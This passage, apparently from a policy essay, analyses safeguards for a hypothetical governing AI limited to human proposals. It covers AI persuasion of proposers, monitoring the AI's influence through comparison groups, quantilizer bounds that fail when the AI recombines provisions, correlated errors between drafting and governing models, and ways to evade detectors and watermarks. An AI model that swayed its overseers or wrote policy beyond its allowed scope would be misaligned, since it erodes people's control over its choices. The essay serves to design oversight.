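Research on AI models trained on selections from their own output has found the same pattern. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model repeatedly trained on only the preferred outputs moves toward the highest-rated kind, and differences in rating disappear. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), mixing in real data makes the process more stable, but the outputs still end up rated higher than the original data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that without outside data, small errors in the ratings can make the process unstable.

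Many proposers have convictions that a few defeats would not change, and people cannot be retrained every year as a model can be. The doubling is therefore an upper limit on how fast a menu would drift under this kind of copying, and the real rate is unknown.

### What the persuasion experiments imply

The AI could also change what proposers and voters believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader.

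The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who voted on which issues to use and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved opinion an average of 8.3 points more than a chat about a nonpolitical topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

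The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured action by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also finds sizable effects on political behavior. These results suggest that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in a survey, though submitting a proposal is a much bigger step than giving away a few pence.

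When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for proposers than for voters, since a legislator who talked with the AI a week before the deadline would submit the proposal while most of the effect remained. However, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and proposers usually know a great deal.

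Covert persuasion worked far less well than open persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

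Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. This is much less reassuring about proposers than about the public, because most people would have no reason to discuss policy with a governing AI, while proposers would have a strong reason to talk to the system that decides whether their plans become law.

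Proposers might also argue back less with the AI than they would with a minister. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Proposers might behave differently if they thought a good argument could raise their score.

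In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence so far that AI has this kind of persuasive power outside experiments. But campaign chatbots have to compete for attention, whereas people who write policy could hardly ignore a governing AI. The AI also would not need to persuade proposers who were already tailoring their proposals to score well with it.

### Scoring decisions without regard to future menus

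One safeguard is to score each policy without counting its effect on later menus. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) shows how this could work, using a simulated agent that can take a long path worth 1 point or a short path worth 10. A person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The safer agent learns from the reward it would get if its actions could not move the person, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

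A governing AI could similarly score each policy as if choosing it would not affect later menus. In the earlier example, plan B would lose its extra 10 points and the AI would pick plan A. Officials could test this by giving the AI the same menu with different information about next year's proposers and checking whether its scores changed.

But an AI that ignores how its choices affect future proposals also ignores when a choice prevents people from making them. Suppose a bill takes away small parties' right to propose policies and saves a little money. The AI would count the savings but not the lost proposals, so it would rank the bill above the status quo. People would therefore have to decide for themselves, without the AI, who may propose policies. Even then, the AI's ordinary decisions about broadcasting, party funding or subsidies could shift power among proposers.

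This method also doesn't prevent side effects, since proposers would copy past winners whether or not the AI had considered that they might. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that a government could also bring back the incentive to influence proposals by replacing versions of the AI based on their long-run results.

### Keeping the AI away from proposers

Barring the AI from advising proposers would prevent the open conversations that changed minds most in the experiments. But it would also stop the AI from warning a legislator that a draft accidentally cut someone's benefits. Proposers' staff could still use other AI tools, which might share the governing AI's preferences.

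Under the ban, the AI would still publish its reasons, which can also persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) finds that a conversation with an AI is 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from it. If published reasons were as persuasive as those messages, they would have roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation on anyone who read them.

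Hiding the AI's reasons would make it less accountable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A government could allow persuasion by having the AI answer proposers' questions only in public, where rivals could challenge its claims.

A rule could also require the AI to say only what is accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but they were far worse at promoting them when instructed to give only accurate information. The rule would help less against an AI that selected true facts to favor one policy, or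 one that believed a mistaken forecast.

Warnings are another option. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Simply labeling it as AI did little. Such a warning works only if someone knows what the AI intends, and when the influence is a side effect, there is no intention to disclose.

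### Comparing menus with an outside group

A government could detect influence without knowing the AI's intentions by asking a separate group for proposals. It would choose members at random from the same kinds of people as the ordinary proposers and give them the same problem and evidence, but not the AI's scores, forecasts, reasons or advice. If wage subsidies made up 40 percent of the ordinary proposals but 20 percent of the separate group's, the AI might have caused the difference.

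The comparison would need many proposals, because a gap between 40 and 20 percent could easily be chance with 20 proposals from each side but would be fairly strong evidence of influence with 100 from each. The gap would not show whether the influence was harmful, since ordinary proposers might favor wage subsidies because they had seen such subsidies succeed.

Keeping the comparison group separate would become harder each year. Its members would live under policies the AI had chosen and hear about them in the news, so any influence those policies had would reach them too. The comparison would therefore understate how much the AI had changed people's ideas. Introducing the AI in randomly chosen regions first would allow a cleaner test for a few years, because people elsewhere would still live under policies chosen by humans.

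## When amending and combining proposals becomes writing policy

A government that limits its governing AI to human proposals might still let it combine parts of them. The AI could then enact policies that nobody proposed, even though people wrote every part. The number of such policies grows very quickly with the number of parts.

A bundle is a policy package assembled from parts of one or more proposals. Suppose five proposers each submit a plan with four provisions, and any provision could take effect without the others. An AI that must choose one whole plan or the status quo has six options, but an AI that can include or leave out each of the 20 provisions has 2^20, or 1,048,576. A person reading one bundle a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to read them all, and each extra provision would double the number of bundles.

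Nearly all of these bundles combine provisions that no proposer had considered together. The 20 provisions form 190 pairs, only 30 of which appear within a single plan. If 1 percent of pairs did serious harm in combination, the other 160 would probably include one or two of them. Any given pair appears in a quarter of all bundles, so the AI could easily pick a bundle with a harmful pair if its score missed the harm.

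### Three packages and a fourth that nobody proposed

Suppose a region has $200 million to spend and is considering three programs (childcare, buses and job training) that cost $100 million each. One proposer wants childcare and buses, another wants childcare and training, and the third wants buses and training. Each program therefore has the support of two of the three proposers. An AI that combined the parts that most proposers support would fund all three, at a cost of $300 million.

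Nobody proposed the bundle, and the region can't afford it. The proposers disagreed about which program to drop. They agreed only that one had to go, and the bundle keeps them all. If each proposer would rather accept a rival's package than run a deficit, all three would prefer any of the original packages to the bundle.

An AI whose score counted the deficit would avoid this mistake, but it could still make the same mistake about a limit its score left out, such as the number of trained staff the region can hire. The proposers might have kept their packages small for that reason without writing it down.

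The example is a case of the paradox of multiple elections. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that when people vote separately on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In another paper on the paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker construct a more extreme case, which can also be applied to spending. Suppose 11 people are deciding which of four programs to fund. Eight of them would fund three programs each, with each program left out by two people, and the other three would fund none. Every program has a majority of 6 to 5, so separate votes would fund all four, even though nobody wants that combination and the most common choice is to fund nothing.

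Something similar happened in California in 1990, when voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County and found that none matched the county's winning combination. This is unsurprising with 268 million possible combinations, so the results for three related propositions on environmental bonds are better evidence. The county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters chose. About 26 percent voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

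A combination with few supporters is not always a bad one. In 1993, the US House approved both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 percent of members voted for both. The two measures could work well together. Brams and colleagues point out that the paradox shows only that few people rank a combination first, and that it may still be an acceptable compromise.

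They suggest letting people vote on combinations of proposals, either by approving as many as they like or by ranking them. But they expect ranking to become a burden beyond about eight combinations. If there are a million, somebody has to cut the list to a handful before the vote, and when only humans can propose policies, the proposers do that.

### Why the safety bound fails for bundles

Taylor's bound covers only options with nonzero probability in the base distribution, which excludes a bundle that nobody proposed. Carey proves that if the AI might pick such a bundle anyway, the possible harm has no limit. The average hidden harm of the proposals gives no information about a policy outside that set.

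Combining ordinary proposals can also produce an extraordinary policy. Suppose a menu of 20 equally weighted proposals includes one that lets people claim a benefit online without an interview, one that pays claims within a day, and one that saves money by ending audits of small payments. Each of these three has a hidden cost of 2, and the other 17 have none. The average hidden cost is 0.3, so a quantilizer with q at 0.25 has an expected hidden cost of at most 0.3/0.25, or 1.2.

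Together, the three provisions would let criminals file thousands of small false claims and collect the money before anyone checked. An AI whose score ignored fraud might rate this bundle above every other option, even though its hidden cost could be 500 or 5,000. A bundle could also weaken the courts, the auditors and the election commission at once, when doing so through separate choices would have taken several years.

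A government could try to restore the bound by assigning weights to bundles. For example, it could assume that each provision is included independently, with a probability equal to the share of proposals that contain it. Each program in the three-package example appears in two thirds of the packages, so funding all three would get a weight of 8/27, or about 30 percent. The bound would then hold, but as a multiple of the average hidden cost of imaginary packages that no person had checked. The method would also treat funding all three as common, even though every proposer had avoided it.

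### When provisions really are independent

Many provisions have nothing to do with each other, and refusing to separate them can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose one party's plan has a school-meals policy worth 50 and a harbor-fees policy worth −20, while its rival's has a school-meals policy worth 10 and a harbor-fees policy worth 15. The better whole plan is worth 30, but combining the first party's school-meals policy with the second party's harbor-fees policy gives 65.

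If the hidden harms of the two policies simply add up, combining them is no worse than adopting each separately. The AI is then making two decisions at once, and the safety bound can apply to each. It is hard to tell which provisions are independent, but there are several ways to find out.

The easiest way to find provisions that depend on each other is to ask the sponsors whether they would still want each one if the others passed or failed. In the three-package example, the sponsor of childcare and buses would say that buses are a bad idea if the region is also paying for childcare and training. Officials can also list what each provision uses, including money, staff, land and legal powers, and look for overlaps.

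A trial gives stronger evidence. Officials could randomly divide towns into four groups that get a wage subsidy, retraining, both or neither. If the subsidy alone raises employment by 3 points, retraining alone raises it by 2 and both together raise it by 5, their effects seem to be independent. If both together raise it by only 3, they are probably helping the same people. These trials are expensive because measuring how two policies interact takes about four times as many towns as measuring the average effect of one of them with the same precision.

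Testing provisions in pairs is not enough. In the three-package example, the region can afford any two programs but not all three, so every pair would pass. Twenty provisions form 1,140 groups of three, far too many for trials. The AI could search these groups for conflicts, but it would miss those involving harms that its score omits. People would need to do some of the checking, and they could reasonably treat provisions as linked until they had evidence otherwise.

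### How amendments change a bill

Legislatures routinely combine and alter proposals. Burke reports that the US House's drafting office prepared 21,484 amendments in the 118th Congress, 46 percent more than four Congresses earlier. A House committee approved the annual defense bill for 2025 by a vote of 57 to 1, when it was 1,008 pages long. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the House agreed to 338 of them and passed a bill of 1,484 pages. Page counts are a poor measure of how much the amendments mattered, but the House clearly passed a different bill from the one the committee had approved.

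An amendment can turn a bill that most members support into one that most oppose. In 1846, President James Polk asked for $2 million to help negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico, and the House added the Wilmot Proviso, which banned slavery in any land acquired. Brams and colleagues use the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of the 172 members' preferences. By that account, members preferred the original bill to no bill by about 130 to 42 and preferred adding the ban by 93 to 79, but they preferred no bill to the amended one by 107 to 65.

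Amending a bill in stages can also produce a combination with little support. In 1932, the House removed a sales tax from a revenue bill, refused to add an income tax, and then added an excise tax. Only 38 members voted for all three outcomes, which made that combination the fifth most popular of the eight possible.

A governing AI that ranked policies by one fixed score would not have the circular preferences that made the Wilmot Proviso so damaging. But opponents of a plan could still spoil it with an amendment if the amended version replaced the original. Keeping the original available alongside the amended version would prevent this.

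Whoever decides which amendments to allow also has power. House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), who are in the minority, complain that the committee has blocked about seven in ten of the amendments submitted to it under the current Speaker. They count 115 bills or other measures in the 118th Congress that came to the floor under closed rules, which bar floor amendments. Their report is partisan, but it shows that a right to amend can mean little if someone else controls its use.

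### Omnibus bills and single-subject rules

An omnibus bill combines many measures in one text, which can help everyone. Suppose three districts each want a local project that would bring them a benefit of 5 and cost each of the other two districts 1. Each project would lose a separate vote by 2 to 1, but a bill with all three would leave every district better off by 3.

The same method can pass projects that do more harm than good. If each project benefits its own district by 3 and harms each of the other two by 2, its total value is −1. Two districts can still combine their projects and gain 1 each, while the third loses 4. This is logrolling, which Wisconsin's highest court once described as uniting minorities behind provisions that could not pass separately.

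Most US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject to prevent logrolling. A similar rule would let a governing AI combine provisions only within one subject. If 20 provisions were split equally among five subjects, each decision would have 16 possible outcomes. But the five decisions together would still have 16^5, or 1,048,576, the same number as without the rule. The rule would make each decision easier to understand without reducing the number of policies the country could end up with.

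A single-subject rule could even cause the problem in the three-package example. Childcare, buses and job training are different subjects, so the rule would split every package and might lead the AI to fund all three programs. The rule works well only when the subjects are independent, and programs that share a budget are not.

### Wisconsin's partial veto

Governors in 44 US states have an item veto, which lets them reject or reduce single items in a spending bill. Wisconsin's governor has a broader power called the partial veto. *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto* (Champagne, Duros and Kasper, 2019) traces this power to complaints about omnibus bills. In 1913, Governor Francis McGovern objected that the legislature was sending bills with 50 to 100 items that a governor had to accept or reject whole. In 1930, voters let the governor approve spending bills "in whole or in part."

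Later governors used this power to write laws by deletion. They struck out individual letters to form new words, until voters banned the practice in 1990. In 1991, one governor made 457 partial vetoes in one budget. In 2005, according to Ballotpedia (2025), Governor Jim Doyle cut a 752-word section to 20 words, forming a new sentence that moved $427 million from transportation to the general fund to support schools. There are about 10^39 ways to keep 20 words out of 752. In 2008, voters banned making new sentences out of parts of old ones.

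That ban did not cover numbers. In 2023, the legislature approved a two-year increase in the revenue that school districts could raise. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers* explains that Governor Tony Evers struck out a hyphen and a "20" to change the year 2025 to 2425, so the increase now lasts 402 years. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto 4 to 3 in 2025. Bond Case Briefs' *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025) says a partial veto must leave a "complete, entire, and workable law," but that law can still be one the legislature never wanted.

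In November 2026, Wisconsin voters barred governors from using the partial veto to create new taxes or fees, with 51 percent in favor (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). Governor Scott Walker had earlier used the partial veto to turn a one-year moratorium on certain school referendum requests into a 1,000-year one. A veto like that may still be possible, since it involved no new tax.

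This history applies closely to a governing AI with the power to edit proposals. Wisconsin's governors could use only words that the legislature had passed, and they still made policies it had not chosen. Each ban stopped one technique, and governors found another. An AI could search far more deletions than a governor's lawyers could, and it might choose an odd version simply because it scored well, without any wish to evade the rules. Wisconsin's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but in 2023 the Senate voted to override and the Assembly never voted.

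### Timing, funding and implementation

Even an AI that must adopt a proposal whole may be able to write policy if the proposal leaves details open. Suppose a proposal allows up to $50 million for retraining, to begin at any time in the next three years. With 36 possible starting months and 51 funding levels in steps of $1 million, that single proposal allows 1,836 combinations. Some are close to a rejection, such as spending $1 million in the last month.

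The Wisconsin veto greatly changed the legislature's policy by changing only how long it would last. The legislature had agreed to raise the limit on school district revenue by $325 per student each year for two years, a total of $650 per student. Extending the annual increases to 402 years would bring the total to more than $130,000 per student.

Changing a program's budget can also change what it does. According to Bauer, governors in most states can only eliminate or reduce spending amounts, but even a reduction can make a program useless. Suppose a training program needs $60 million for buildings and teachers before it can accept its first student. Cutting its budget from $100 million to $50 million would waste the whole $50 million, and nobody would have proposed a program of that size.

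A law can also create a program and leave its funding for later. *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a Wisconsin law that set up a state literacy office and a coaching program but gave them no money. The state budget had put $50 million for literacy under the control of a legislative committee. A later bill created accounts for the programs but put $0 in them. When the governor used partial vetoes to merge the accounts, the court ruled unanimously that a bill with no money in it was not a spending bill, so he could not partially veto it. If an AI controlled the release of funds in such a system, it could decide whether a program existed in practice, even though people had written every word of the law.

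Sponsors could limit this discretion by stating an amount, a start date, an end date and who is eligible. Where they can't be precise, they could set a range and a default. Officials who answer to voters could make the remaining decisions. Some flexibility is useful, since costs change and contractors fail, but the AI should not get it just because a sponsor omitted a detail.

### Four rules for combining proposals

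A government could choose among four rules, which give the AI increasing freedom.

| Rule | Likely result in the three-package example | Does the safety bound apply? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texts only | One of the three original packages | Yes | Good provisions can be stuck in bad packages |
| Human-made amendments only | An original package, or a compromise that someone files | Yes, if amended versions join the menu before the AI scores it | Somebody has to think of the right amendment |
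| AI-made bundles that need a human sponsor | All three programs, but only if a sponsor agrees | In form, but the average hidden cost may be much higher | Sponsors may approve what they don't understand |
| Free recombination | All three programs, for $300 million | No | The AI is in effect writing policy |

Amendments written by people can solve problems that choosing among whole proposals can't. In the three-package example, someone could propose funding all three programs at two thirds of their planned cost, which fits the $200 million budget. People who know the programs could judge whether each would still work at that size. Each proposer's fixed share could cover all their amended versions, so that filing many of them wouldn't give the proposer extra weight.

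In 1925, a Wisconsin state senator proposed something like the third rule. The governor could send a bill back with recommended amendments, which would become law if a majority in each house agreed. The legislature rejected the idea. For a governing AI, the rule is attractive because the AI could point out combinations that people had missed, and a person would have to defend the bundle in public.

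The weakness is that the AI would have picked the bundle from a million possibilities because it scored well, so its high score is especially likely to reflect errors in the scoring. Suppose a sponsor notices a serious hidden harm 80 percent of the time. One harmful bundle then has a 20 percent chance of approval. If the AI offers five different harmful bundles, and the sponsor's chance of noticing is the same and independent each time, the chance that at least one is approved is 67 percent. A government that used this rule would need to limit how many bundles the AI could offer and ask people other than the sponsor to look for harmful interactions.

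Free recombination gives up most of what the restriction was meant to achieve, because the AI decides which parts go into the final policy, even though people wrote them. Allowing only human-made amendments seems the best starting point, because people can repair packages and every option is still one that somebody chose to put forward. Sponsors could also submit unrelated provisions as separate proposals, each with its own menu, once officials had checked that they were independent. The region could then get the better school-meals policy and the better harbor fees without the AI combining anything.

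## Proposals sponsored by people but drafted by AI

Even if a governing AI never edits a proposal, a different AI may have written it. A legislator can ask a chatbot to write a bill, then sign and submit it. Whether the bill qualifies depends on if "human-proposed" means that a person wrote the policy, understands it or endorses it.

### Written, understood or endorsed

| Proposal | Did a person write it? | Does the sponsor understand it? | Does the sponsor endorse it? |
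|---|---|---|---|
| A resident's own plan, which a chatbot puts into legal language | The idea, but not the text | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-written plan that the sponsor studies for a month | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-written plan that the sponsor signs unread | No | No | Yes |
| A lobbyist's model bill that the sponsor signs unread | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bill that a legislator writes to embarrass a rival and hopes will fail | Yes | Yes | No |

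Requiring a person to write the policy keeps the options independent of AI. The argument that human proposals contain unwritten knowledge and are rarely bizarre depends on people having thought of them. Requiring the sponsor to understand the policy protects accountability, because the sponsor can then explain it and may notice what is wrong with it. Requiring the sponsor to endorse the policy protects people's authority over which policies the AI considers. This last requirement is the easiest to check, since a signature is enough, but it excludes the fewest proposals.

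The author of a proposal's text may not be the source of its idea. For example, an aide might ask a chatbot for ten ideas and write up the best one by hand. The source of the idea usually matters more for independence, but drafting matters too. Whether a bill hands out money as a grant or a tax deduction can decide who benefits, and a chatbot drafting the bill may make that choice without the sponsor noticing.

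### AI drafting in legislatures

A few US legislators have disclosed AI drafting since 2023, when Clyde Vanel of the New York Assembly used it for a bill about rental agreements. By August 2026, AI drafting was becoming routine in the US House, according to four congressional staffers who spoke to Politico. The Next Web reports that Politico also interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked with the House's drafting office. One anonymous person who had advised the office had the impression that it spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch.

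The reported errors are small but could change what a law does. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists wrong citations, confusion between tax credits, deductions and grants, and definitions of "state" that leave out Washington, DC, and tribal nations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found similar citation errors when they tested 15 models without internet access. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

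It is less clear that AI has greatly increased the number of requests to the office. Gizmodo's *'It's Absolutely Terrifying'* mentions a 72 percent rise in requests in connection with AI. But Burke gave that figure for only the first 60 days of the current Congress, did not attribute it to AI, and said that requests had been rising over several Congresses. Some AI-written drafts may now get no legal review, since the office will format a client's text without checking it.

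The House's rules on using AI to draft bills are weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the rules let AI help write a bill but not finalize it. Most staffers interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which the House or Senate had disciplined someone for breaking them. One staffer pasted a chatbot's answer, including the words "Claude responded," into the official summary of a defense amendment, which broke no rule.

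Legislators can also use AI to write proposals that will get past a gatekeeper. A group of House conservatives built the "Byrd Bot" to generate bills that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what can go in a budget bill that can pass by a simple majority. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the group used it for a plan with $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. Proposers could build a similar tool to write policies that fit a governing AI's scoring rule.

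State legislators often have less help and lean on AI more. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes Scott Odenbach, a South Dakota representative who has asked the chatbot Grok for first drafts of bills but could not recall which ones. A rule requiring sponsors to report AI drafting would fail in his case even if he were honest.

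In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used software to look for AI writing in motions, or proposals, from members of the Swedish parliament and in written statements to the UK Parliament. The software flagged 0.03 percent of the Swedish motions in the 2021–22 session, before ChatGPT, and 6.5 percent in 2025–26. The share of UK statements flagged rose from 0.1 percent in 2021 to 2.1 percent in early 2026. The latest figures were 9 percent for Sweden and 15 percent for the UK when the researchers counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph. They found no text in either country that disclosed using AI.

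In December 2026, Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws* (2026), the amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it, but would still allow AI to draft laws. Krell did not say who would decide this or how. In effect, the amendment would test for something close to human understanding of the law. Ryan Calo, a law professor, warns that such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval to take effect.

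### Public comments that people did not write

AI can also fake public support for a policy or opposition to it. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for much of Southern California was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The agency usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises its use of AI. The agency's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

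Staff contacted some of the people whose names were on the messages, about 175 according to Planning Magazine, and five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three said they had not. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. The agency also did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that agency insiders thought the messages almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, and the consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments opposed them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state legislators have since asked California's attorney general to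 investigate.

For a public comment, endorsement matters more than authorship. A person who reads an AI-written letter, agrees with it and sends it has expressed a real opinion, but a letter sent without the person's knowledge doesn't meet even this minimal standard. If a government weighted proposals by the number of supporting comments, a campaign like this one could determine most of the weighting.

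Looking for duplicates will not reliably expose such campaigns. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of comments on US federal rules, notes that campaigns increasingly evade duplicate-matching software with small variations, including AI rewrites. It calls reliable detection of AI rewrites an open problem. The California agency is considering verifying that each commenter is a real person who meant to comment, which would deal with forged names without requiring anyone to determine who wrote the text.

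### When the drafter and the governing AI make the same mistakes

AI drafting is most dangerous when the drafting model resembles the governing AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each overlooks a certain kind of harm 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it 1 percent of the time. If they are the same model, both may overlook it 10 percent of the time. If the governing AI overlooks 60 percent of the harms that the drafter missed, both overlook it 6 percent of the time, and most of the benefit of a second check is lost.

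The evidence suggests that different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

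Buying the drafting tool and the governing AI from different companies would help only a little. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often in one dataset and 7 points more often in the other. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the government chooses the best governing AI and legislators choose the best drafting tool, the two systems may therefore make the same mistakes.

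Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In the Colombian test, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, while the best single model scored over 90 percent. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they referred to documents the models had not seen. Still, the result casts doubt on the method of Kent Roe, another South Dakota representative, who asks a chatbot the same question ten times and trusts it if nine answers are similar, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

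Scoring a policy is more like judging a job applicant than answering an exam question. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since a mistake there makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

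How far models also propose the same ideas is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give strikingly similar answers on open-ended tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that the comparison made similarity too easy to find, because it set answers to one question against answers to unrelated questions. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about something else. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, and better prompts made the answers more varied. Legislators could use such prompts to get a wider range of ideas, but variety would not correct a mistake that all the models make about a policy's effects.

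Shared mistakes in the proposals on a menu can add up even if nobody cheats. Suppose five of 20 proposing bodies ask a popular chatbot for help, and each gets a plan with the same flaw, which causes 100 units of hidden harm. The other 15 plans cause none. A quantilizer with q at 0.25 draws at random from the five highest-scoring plans. If the governing AI's scores are unrelated to the flaw, it picks a flawed plan a quarter of the time, for an expected hidden harm of 25. If it misses the flaw, as the chatbot did, and ranks all five flawed plans at the top, it always picks one, and the expected hidden harm is 100.

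Taylor's theorem still holds, but the bound is also 100, so it gives no protection. Limiting each body to a fixed weight doesn't help, because each of the five used only its own share. Giving extra weight to ideas that several groups arrived at separately would make matters worse, as it would with copied model bills.

Shared mistakes also put good human proposals at a disadvantage. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A governing AI could likewise underrate an official's plan that relies on something the AI doesn't know.

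Keeping the scoring rule secret would also offer less protection if the chatbots that draft proposals were similar to the governing AI. A proposer who couldn't see the governing AI's scores could test drafts on a chatbot that scored policies in much the same way.

Before choosing a governing AI, a government could measure the overlap by testing the candidates and the most popular chatbots on past policies whose results are known. It would need to allow for questions that mislead almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends partly on how tempting the wrong answers are, so it compares each pair's shared mistakes with how often other models make the same ones.

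### Detectors and watermarks

People are generally poor at recognizing AI writing. Suvanto and colleagues cite several studies in which readers were right 50 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance, though four reviewers of research proposals did better in the physics study described earlier. Software does better still. Suvanto and colleagues trained a detector on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on AI versions of the same texts. It correctly classified 95 percent of unseen paragraphs in English and 97 percent in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6 percent of the human paragraphs in English and 4 percent in Swedish.

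Those error rates are too high for deciding who may propose a policy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are AI-written, and a detector catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 6 percent of the other 900. People wrote 54 of the 149 proposals it flags. Some research suggests that detectors are also biased against people writing in a second language, who may have few other ways to influence policy.

Whole documents are easier to classify than paragraphs. Among texts from before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged only one whole document in each country. But nobody knows which later texts were written by AI, so nobody can count how many the detector missed. Suvanto and colleagues think swapping a few words would seldom fool it, though they note that deliberate rewriting can defeat such tools. Statutes might be harder to classify than motions, since human drafters use stock phrases too.

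A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company builds into its model's output, for example by making the model favor certain words. A proposer could avoid it by using a model whose company doesn't add one. Ordinary legal editing could also remove it. If the House's drafting office completely rewrote a chatbot's bill, the watermark would probably disappear, but the policy would still be the chatbot's.

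Detectors and watermarks identify an AI's words, but whether a menu of proposals is independent of the AI depends mostly on where the ideas came from. A strict ban enforced with these tools would catch a resident who used a chatbot to write up her own plan and miss an aide who copied out a chatbot's plan by hand. Detectors are better suited to estimating how common AI drafting is, as in Sweden, because a few mistakes hardly change the total.

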